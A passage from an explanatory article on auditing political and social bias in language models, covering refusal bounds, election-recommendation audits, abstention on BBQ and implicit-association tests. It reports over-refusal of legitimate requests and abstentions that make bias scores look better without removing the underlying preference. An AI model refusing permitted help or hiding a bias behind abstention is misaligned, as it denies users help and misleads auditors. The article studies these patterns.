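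Some conclusions hold whichever applicant the model would have chosen in the runs it refused. Applicant B's range is 20% to 40%, so A would be at least level with B even if every refusal had gone to B. A's lower bound is also well above an equal share of 25%. D's range is 8% to 28%, which includes 25%, so the apparent bias against D depends on the refusals.

These bounds are most useful for estimating what would happen if the model stopped refusing, perhaps after an update or with a more insistent prompt. They hold if the answers in the other runs stay the same.

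In Baldwin's award audit, the share of awards going to Black students lies between 53% and 73% for GPT-3.5, so the model would still favour them even if all 404 missing choices had gone to White students. For GPT-4, the range is 15% to 86%, so the near-even split among the choices it made is weak evidence of what it would do if it always chose. Comparisons between groups need the same caution when one group's requests are refused more often, as Kashif and colleagues found for North Koreans.

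*LLMs as voting advice machines* gives results for 12 models, which either recommended a US party to voters or refused. Their refusal rates ranged from 6.7% to 91.7%. The table shows the calculated Democratic share and its bounds for four of the models.

| Model | Refusal rate | Democratic share of recommendations | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.7% | 48% | 45% to 52% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 51% | 32% to 69% |
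| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 50% | 17% to 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 100% | 8% to 100% |

The first three models have almost identical selection frequencies, but only Grok's bounds are narrow enough to rule out a large imbalance. Gemini 3 Flash recommended Democrats in 8.3% of its answers and never recommended anyone else. Models tended to avoid answering unless a voter fitted a party very well, so Gemini's one-sided result may depend on which voters it gave recommendations to.

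### The Convovo election audit

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 appeared to favour opposite parties in the US midterm elections. Convovo, a conversational AI research and design studio led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, had asked them whom to vote for in each race. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), the prompt required one name and told the model not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. It named the race but not the candidates, and both models could search the web.

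*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from Convovo's public data. The main sample covers 479 races with three runs each, or 1,437 answers per model.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The size of each model's lean depends on the denominator.

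| Model and favoured party | Share of two-party picks | Share of all answers (lower bound) | Share if every refusal had gone to that party (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Democrat | 97.4% | 75.3% | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.7, Republican | 91.7% | 66.2% | 92.3% |

News coverage focused on the first column. For example, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok recommended a Republican in 92% of the nearly 500 races, but that figure excludes refusals, which were 26% of its answers. The direction of the lean is much more certain than its size. Even if every refusal had been a pick for another party, GPT would still have picked Democrats in three quarters of its answers and Grok would have picked Republicans in two thirds.

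Convovo also summarised the three runs for each race by taking the candidate the model named most often, and recorded a refusal only if the model refused all three times. This hides many refusals. If a model refused a third of its runs at random, only 4% of races would count as refusals.

The skew limits how much the picks could vary between runs. Democrats received 97.4% of GPT's two-party picks, so two picks in the same race could name different parties at most about 5% of the time on average. For Grok, the limit is about 15%. GPT could vary much more in whether it answered at all. It refused 22% of the time, so up to 34% of pairs of runs could consist of one answer and one refusal, but the totals can't show how often this happened.

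There is no obvious baseline for which party a model should recommend. One possible baseline is the preference of local voters, but neither GPT nor Grok matched it. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

The audit also doesn't measure group sensitivity, because Convovo didn't present the same candidate under different party labels. A preference for a party could therefore come from its policies, its candidates or the web pages that the model found. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as sexual harassment claims, so the party label can't have been the only influence.

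The models' sources also differed. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh suspects that both models searched for material that supported a lean they already had.

### The election audit without search

Convovo repeated the test with web search off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. According to 林, Grok refused all three runs in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Grok therefore refused at least 1,323 times, compared with 375 in the main test. GPT refused between 129 and 1,001 times, because it could have refused once or twice in any of the other races, so it may have refused more or less often than before. Convovo changed the search setting and the candidate information together,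 so it is unclear which one affected Grok.

In a smaller sample of 30 races without search, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and picked three Democrats. Parikh concluded that GPT learned its lean in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

The evidence is good for GPT, since 24 of its 25 picks still went to Democrats without search results, but weaker for Grok. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's Republican lean disappeared, but Grok refused 27 times, and the Republican share could have been anywhere from 0% to 90% if it had always answered. All three of its picks went to Democrats, a selection frequency of 100% with a 95% Wilson interval that starts at 44%. The result shows that Grok rarely chose without search, but not that it chose evenly.

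Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see, so hidden instructions may have affected its answers. The consumer apps for both models refused the same question, and OpenAI objects that its developer interface doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience.

### Abstention and forced choice

When a test offers a neutral option, a model can get a better bias score without changing whom it favours. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) examined this in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, using more than a million prompts and 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. Their data include 12 pairs, each with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests and respond as an assistant.

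They used BBQ questions in two forms. In the ambiguous form, the story doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. In the clear form, the story does contain it. For ambiguous questions, their bias score simplifies to:

bias score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers)/all answers

An abstention increases only the denominator. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped answer 80 times out of 100 and the counter-stereotyped answer 20 times, for a score of 60. If it instead abstains 90% of the time but keeps the same four-to-one preference in its other answers, its score falls to 6. The score for clear questions doesn't have this problem because it leaves abstentions out of the denominator.

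| Model | Ambiguous, base | Ambiguous, tuned | Clear, base | Clear, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 | 1.4 | 31.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4 | 0.2 | 6.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.9 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.6 |

Tuning moved the ambiguous score closer to zero in eight of the 12 pairs and further away in the other four. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning worked mainly by increasing abstention. On ambiguous questions where the base model had named a person, the tuned version answered "unknown" more than 50% of the time for Gemma 3 12B and about 40% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. Abstention probably isn't the whole explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, because its score also fell sharply on the clear questions, where abstentions don't count.

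Llama 3.2 3B became more stereotyped even though it replaced a very high share of its earlier answers with "unknown". Jeong and colleagues traced this to which answers it replaced. Suppose a base model gives 60 stereotyped answers and 40 counter-stereotyped ones, for a score of 20. If tuning changes 10 of the stereotyped answers and 30 of the counter-stereotyped ones to "unknown", 50 and 10 remain, and the score doubles to 40. An auditor who measured only abstention would record an improvement even though the bias score had worsened.

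Forcing a model to choose could also reverse an apparent improvement. Jeong and colleagues used UnQover, whose questions offer two possible people and no neutral option. Stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small tuned models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4o mini, which often abstained on BBQ, favoured women in its UnQover answers. Jeong and colleagues infer that abstention hides bias without removing it.

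BBQ and UnQover contain different questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions instead of the missing "unknown" option. Removing "unknown" from the same BBQ questions, as Vo and colleagues did in their work on the B-score, would be a cleaner test. Removing the option also doesn't always force a choice, since Jeong and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of the paper that some models with heavy safety training still replied that the question couldn't be answered.

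Abstaining is a mistake only on BBQ's clear questions, where the story provides the answer. An audit should therefore report abstention separately for clear and ambiguous questions.

Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal activity of five base models with that of their tuned versions, using a measure that reaches 1 when two patterns are equivalent. Matching layers scored at least 0.94 on average. The researchers suggest that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them. The result fits that view but can't establish it, because the measure covers everything a model represents about a prompt, and removing a stereotype might change only a small part of that.

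### A slant without a recommendation

A model that almost never recommends a candidate can still give different information to different users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University audit of 160 US ChatGPT users just before the midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges without access to the memory setting rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side).

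The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A selection frequency would have been based on almost no data, and the low number of recommendations could have been mistaken for neutrality. The slant ratings, however, showed a difference between memory-on and memory-off answers. It was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, larger than the difference between two memory-off answers, which the researchers used as a noise floor.

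That difference has no direction, so it could mean only that memory makes answers more variable. On the signed measure, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), which makes variability less likely to be the full explanation. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. People from different parties also discuss different things with ChatGPT, so the audit can't establish whether the model inferred their party or responded to other details in its memory.

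### Score combinations

Several explanations can fit the same combination of scores, so each pattern calls for a further check.

| Pattern | What it can mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed choices, low run-to-run variability | A firm preference, a fixed preference for a list position, or a correct answer | Shuffle the options and compare with a justified baseline |
| Skewed choices, many refusals | A strong preference, or willingness to answer only certain cases | Calculate the bounds and compare refusals case by case |
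| Even choices overall, low variability within each prompt | A position preference, or different favourites on different prompts | Calculate selection frequencies for each prompt and list order |
| Even choices overall, high variability within each prompt | Random choice, or small preferences that cancel out across prompts | Run each prompt more often |
| Similar answers for both groups, large refusal gap | Less help for one group, or a real difference in risk | Keep the group fixed and vary the source of the risk |
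| Flip rate well above the noise floor, signed gap near zero | Biases in opposite directions that cancel out | Calculate the signed gap for each type of case |
| Flip rate close to the noise floor, clear signed gap | A consistent group difference that random flips obscure | Repeat with more matched pairs |
| Bias score near zero, many abstentions | Appropriate caution, or a preference that the neutral option hides | Remove the neutral option from the same questions, and add questions with clear answers |
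| Few explicit choices, measurable slant | Different emphasis for different users, or a bias in the judge | Use human raters who don't know the group |
| Low scores on every measure | Little bias, too few cases, or a prompt that leaves no room for differences | Plant a difference of known size and see whether the audit finds it |

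## What the scores show about a model in use

Every score in an audit summarises a model's answers to particular prompts. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model prefers one group or treats its users fairly. Inferring that from the score requires an extra assumption.

| Score | Common reading | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| One option chosen often | The model prefers that option | It would still favour the option if the wording, order and task changed |
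| Frequent refusals | The model is neutral | It refuses matching requests about the other side equally often |
| Frequent refusals | The model excludes some users | The request was legitimate, and those users lose help that others get |
| Answers change with the group | The model discriminates | The group is irrelevant to the right answer |
| Answers stay the same between runs | The model has a settled disposition | The answers would also stay the same in other conversations and at other settings |

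Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what its name suggests. The "ethical sensitivity" score in the dilemma study lacks construct validity because it counts how often a model avoids choosing. Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in work on Swedish politics, treat validity as something to test with data. A valid measure should correlate with outside criteria, reproduce known patterns and stay stable when the analysis changes. Two narrower terms are criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside measure, such as the decisions a model makes in real use, and discriminant validity, which means that the score doesn't mainly reflect something else, such as how capable the model is.

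### Testing the premises

The assumption that a model has a stable preference on an issue often fails when the task changes. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.3 on 77 writing tasks about introducing a third legal gender in Sweden. Grok supported the proposal in 12 texts, opposed it in 37, was balanced or unclear in 25, and refused three times. It leaned against the proposal overall, but an auditor using only one of the tasks could have reported support, opposition or neutrality.

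Refusal rates alone can't establish that a model is neutral. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports a sorting test that illustrates this. Almost all the refusals occurred in the parts about race, where one instruction was to sort White names as pleasant and Black names as unpleasant, and another was to do the reverse.

| Model | Refusal rate, all ten tests | Share of refusals on stereotyped pairings |
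|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 6% | 15% |

Each instruction insults one group, so a neutral policy would refuse both about equally often. Only gpt-oss-20b came close to this. Claude's overall refusal rate was similar, but it mostly refused to call Black names unpleasant, while o3-mini mostly refused the opposite instruction.

Deciding whether group sensitivity is discrimination requires a judgement about whether the task justifies different answers for different groups. For example, there is a good medical reason for a model to suggest a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain but not for a man. The matched loan applications discussed earlier are designed so that nothing justifies a different answer.

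A model's answers can depend on the test setup. In the Convovo election audit, Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans, but it mostly refused when the auditors turned off web search and named the candidates. Its Republican picks therefore can't be attributed to the model's disposition alone.

### The Swedish writing tasks

People often ask chatbots to write or explain something rather than choose between two names. The Swedish study, led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested that kind of request before the country's September 2026 election. The researchers took 97 issues from popular online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 tasks based on real user requests, such as writing a speech, an opinion piece or a social media caption. Each prompt had one version that gave no view, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad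 idea. Across six models, this made 148,302 prompts, all in Swedish.

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a five-step scale from wholly supportive to wholly opposed, with refusals as a separate category. The researchers scored these steps from 2 to −2 and averaged the scores for each issue. They then calculated the average distance between each model's scores and each party's positions on the 97 voter-guide issues. The table covers the prompts with no stated view. "Mostly" means at least half of the texts on an issue.

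| Model | Issues with mostly balanced or unclear texts | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Nearest party (distance) | Furthest party (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | Social Democrats (1.48) | Christian Democrats (1.79) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | Social Democrats (1.45) | Christian Democrats (1.82) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | Social Democrats (1.49) | Christian Democrats (1.79) |
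| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | Social Democrats (1.45) | Christian Democrats (1.81) |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | Social Democrats (1.52) | Left Party (1.78) |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | Social Democrats (1.49) | Left Party (1.92) |

No model showed a significant difference between parties after correction for multiple comparisons, so the table isn't evidence that the models support the Social Democrats. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. It scored 1.22 on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

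The distance score also has a validity problem, because a balanced text scores 0 but the voter guides allow only −2, −1, 1 or 2 for a party. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be nearest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever side it took. GPT is the most affected because it mostly wrote balanced texts.

A model could also score in the middle because it supports whatever proposal the prompt mentions. Such a model will side with left-wing parties on some issues and right-wing parties on others, so its average distance from each will be similar. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. When the prompt gave no view, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. Some of the tasks, such as creating five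 arguments about a proposal, can easily be read as requests for support.

Direct instructions influenced the texts far more than any default lean did. Between 83% and 93% of texts, depending on the model, supported a proposal when the prompt called it a good idea, and at least 97% opposed it when the prompt called it a bad idea. The researchers ran each prompt once, at temperature zero, and had not finished checking the classifier against human coders.

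### Writing tasks and forced votes

The Swedish results neither confirm nor contradict the Convovo audit, in which GPT and Grok favoured opposite US parties. Convovo required models to give one name, while the Swedish prompts allowed a balanced text. The two studies also used different versions of GPT and Grok, different languages and different party systems. Because a very small lean is enough to decide a forced choice, a model could write balanced texts about most policies and still name the same party every time it had to choose.

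Other studies suggest that the answer format isn't the only cause of the difference. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Swedish writing tasks, tested ten models with 2.49 million English prompts. On a subset of issues, all ten were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than of Republican voters, so a lean can also appear in ordinary writing tasks. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that chatbots tended to favour certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for. Denmark also has many parties, so a multi-party system doesn't guarantee a balanced result.

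Whether a model scores as neutral or slanted also depends on whether the test measures its distance from party positions, the direction of its arguments or readers' impressions of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro gave exclusively left-leaning answers in 70% of cases. The Swedish study placed the same model near the middle. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a third approach, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

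### Low bias in one domain and another

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that shows little bias in one kind of work also shows little in others. They ran eight models on 12 datasets covering nine uses, including medicine, law, hiring and education, and converted each result to a fairness score from 0 to 1. They conclude that bias doesn't transfer predictably from one use to another. The table shows four of the datasets, with higher scores meaning less measured bias.

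| Model | Stereotype questions (BBQ) | Hiring | Court cases | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
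| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

In these figures, the eight models' BBQ scores have a correlation of 0.88 with their scores for hiring, 0.09 with those for education and −0.86 with those for court cases. A buyer who relied on BBQ would have ranked the models fairly well for hiring but, by this measure, nearly in reverse order for court cases. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and other domains might give different ones.

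The court results probably reflect ability as much as fairness. The Llama models classified the cases poorly, with accuracy scores (F1) of 12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Llama scores also varied less between groups, by 1.3 to 1.7 points compared with 5.0 to 6.9 for the others. As a proportion of accuracy, the variation overlaps, at 5% to 14% for Llama and 8% to 15% for the others. A model that gets most cases wrong for everyone has little room to do worse for one group, so a good fairness score here does little to distinguish a fair model from an inaccurate one.

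HALF also treats refusals as unfair. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental health dataset, including legitimate ones that mentioned a "minor" or "teenager", and received a fairness score of 0.20. Treating refusal as exclusion fits these cases well, because refusing to assess a teenager's distress withholds help that an adult could get.

Mekky and colleagues also combine the 12 scores into one, giving severe harms three times the weight of mild ones. They report that this changes the ranking considerably and that GPT-4.1 drops from 60.3 to 47.5. However, the published "unweighted" figures match each model's BBQ score, not the average of its 12 scores. GPT-4.1's plain average is 48.6, so the weights lowered it by only about one point. Most of the reported drop comes from comparing a score on BBQ alone with an average across all the tasks.

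### Developer interface and consumer product

Most of these audits send prompts through a developer interface, which lets other software use a model. ChatGPT users reach the model through an app that adds its own instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI objected to the Convovo audit because of this difference, and the ChatGPT app refused to answer the audit's question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also objected that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation.

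OpenAI's objection is fair for ChatGPT's answer to that question. But other companies build products on the interface, as Сизов's report points out, and these don't automatically inherit ChatGPT's instructions. An election guide running on the same model might recommend candidates unless its developer prevented it. This also needs testing, because the guide would add its own instructions and sources.

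Parikh, who led the audit, also replied that he later used simple prompts to get the consumer apps to make recommendations, and that these largely matched his earlier results. The news report gives no counts for this test. He expects the same leanings to affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues a voter should consider most important.

Princeton's field audit tested ChatGPT through 160 users' own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project argues that audits through the interface miss personalisation. In the audit, answers shifted towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to about one answer in 12 moving by a full point on the seven-point scale.

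Individual answers could change much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, where −3 is the most pro-Democratic rating. The researchers chose that pair as an illustration, so it isn't typical. Across the audit, the differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone changed little.

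If a model's answers shifted towards each user's own side, the shifts would cancel out when an auditor averaged over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Even an audit of the real app would not detect them unless the auditor recorded each user's party. Turning memory off doesn't give a completely impersonal baseline, because the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location.

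The researchers say these preliminary numbers may change. Participants came from only five states and had to install a browser extension. The audit used their real accounts and memories, but the researchers wrote the questions, so it doesn't capture what participants would have asked on their own.

### Explicit answers and hidden associations

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it in a less obvious task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test, which provides two names and a list of words and tells the model to write one of the names after each word. For Julia and Ben, with words about weddings and offices, the score is:

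bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets all seven wedding words and Ben all seven office words, the score is 1. If Julia gets three of the wedding words and Ben gets six of the office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Zero means no association in either direction.

The eight models showed stereotyped associations on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Changing GPT-4's temperature didn't affect the general result.

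Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions. Each model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a wedding workshop and which a management workshop. The choices again followed most of the stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time for women studying science and 100% of the time for women studying humanities.

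To link the two tests, the researchers put both in a single prompt. An increase in the word score from 0 to 1 multiplied GPT-4's odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance of such a decision to about 73%. Some of this link could come from GPT-4 staying consistent with its own word list, which was still in the context. The decisions also closely resemble the word test, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how well the results apply to real situations.

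The word test is a forced choice, so even a weak association can produce the maximum score. It also measures association, which isn't necessarily belief or intention. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly with those from human tests, and suggest using the word test as an early sign of where to look for biased decisions. They don't want every score to be zero, because a model with no knowledge of stereotypes couldn't recognise one.

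The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a similar test on Dutch street slang. All the models linked the slang to names associated with a migration background, and larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had the strongest associations. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups outright made the bias stronger. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduced bias on the word test, but only in some cases.

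### Reasoning length as a measure

Lee and Lai looked for associations in the amount of text a model generates before it answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, and the figures here come from the September 2025 preprint. The study adapts the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words under different pairings. The model receives an instruction such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", then sorts a name like Steve. The other condition reverses the pairings. Lee and Lai counted the reasoning tokens in each condition, sending 12,920 requests to each of the three commercial models.

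OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern in most of the ten tests. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for the stereotyped pairings. Its reasoning often discussed bias and sometimes named the association test, but Lee and Lai found that this didn't account for the difference in token use.

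An audit that scored only the final answers would miss these differences in reasoning length, because a model could sort every name as instructed and still use more tokens in one condition. Longer reasoning alone is weak evidence of prejudice, since in the control tests all five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Reasoning length seems to track how unusual a pairing is, whether or not it concerns a social group. Lee and Lai didn't test whether the extra tokens lead to worse decisions about anyone.

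Asking a model to check itself isn't a reliable substitute for these tests. GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own answers. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked "could you be wrong?" That question was a hint, so the example doesn't show that the model would notice the bias without one.

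### The case for artificial prompts

In ordinary conversations, people from different groups ask about different things, so any gap in the answers may come from the questions. An artificial prompt can keep the question fixed and change one detail. Princeton's audit lacked this control because the researchers could turn each user's memory on or off but couldn't choose what it contained. A follow-up through the developer interface could add one invented memory at a time to find out which details change the answers.

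Artificial prompts are also easier to repeat. Another auditor can send the same text next month to check whether an update has changed the answers, whereas users' chat histories are private and keep growing. Artificial prompts also make models easier to compare, because Bruinsma and colleagues could give all six the same 24,717 prompts. People who choose Grok may differ from people who choose ChatGPT, so a comparison of their real conversations would mix differences between users with differences between models.

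Auditors can use invented people for some tests that would be unethical with real ones. For example, they can change the race of an invented emergency patient thousands of times without affecting anyone's treatment.

Artificial prompts can be realistic. Bai and colleagues suggest that tests predict decisions better when they closely resemble those decisions. An auditor of a hiring tool could use the employer's own instructions, application forms and model settings, let the model reject everyone if the employer would allow that, and still change only the applicant's name.
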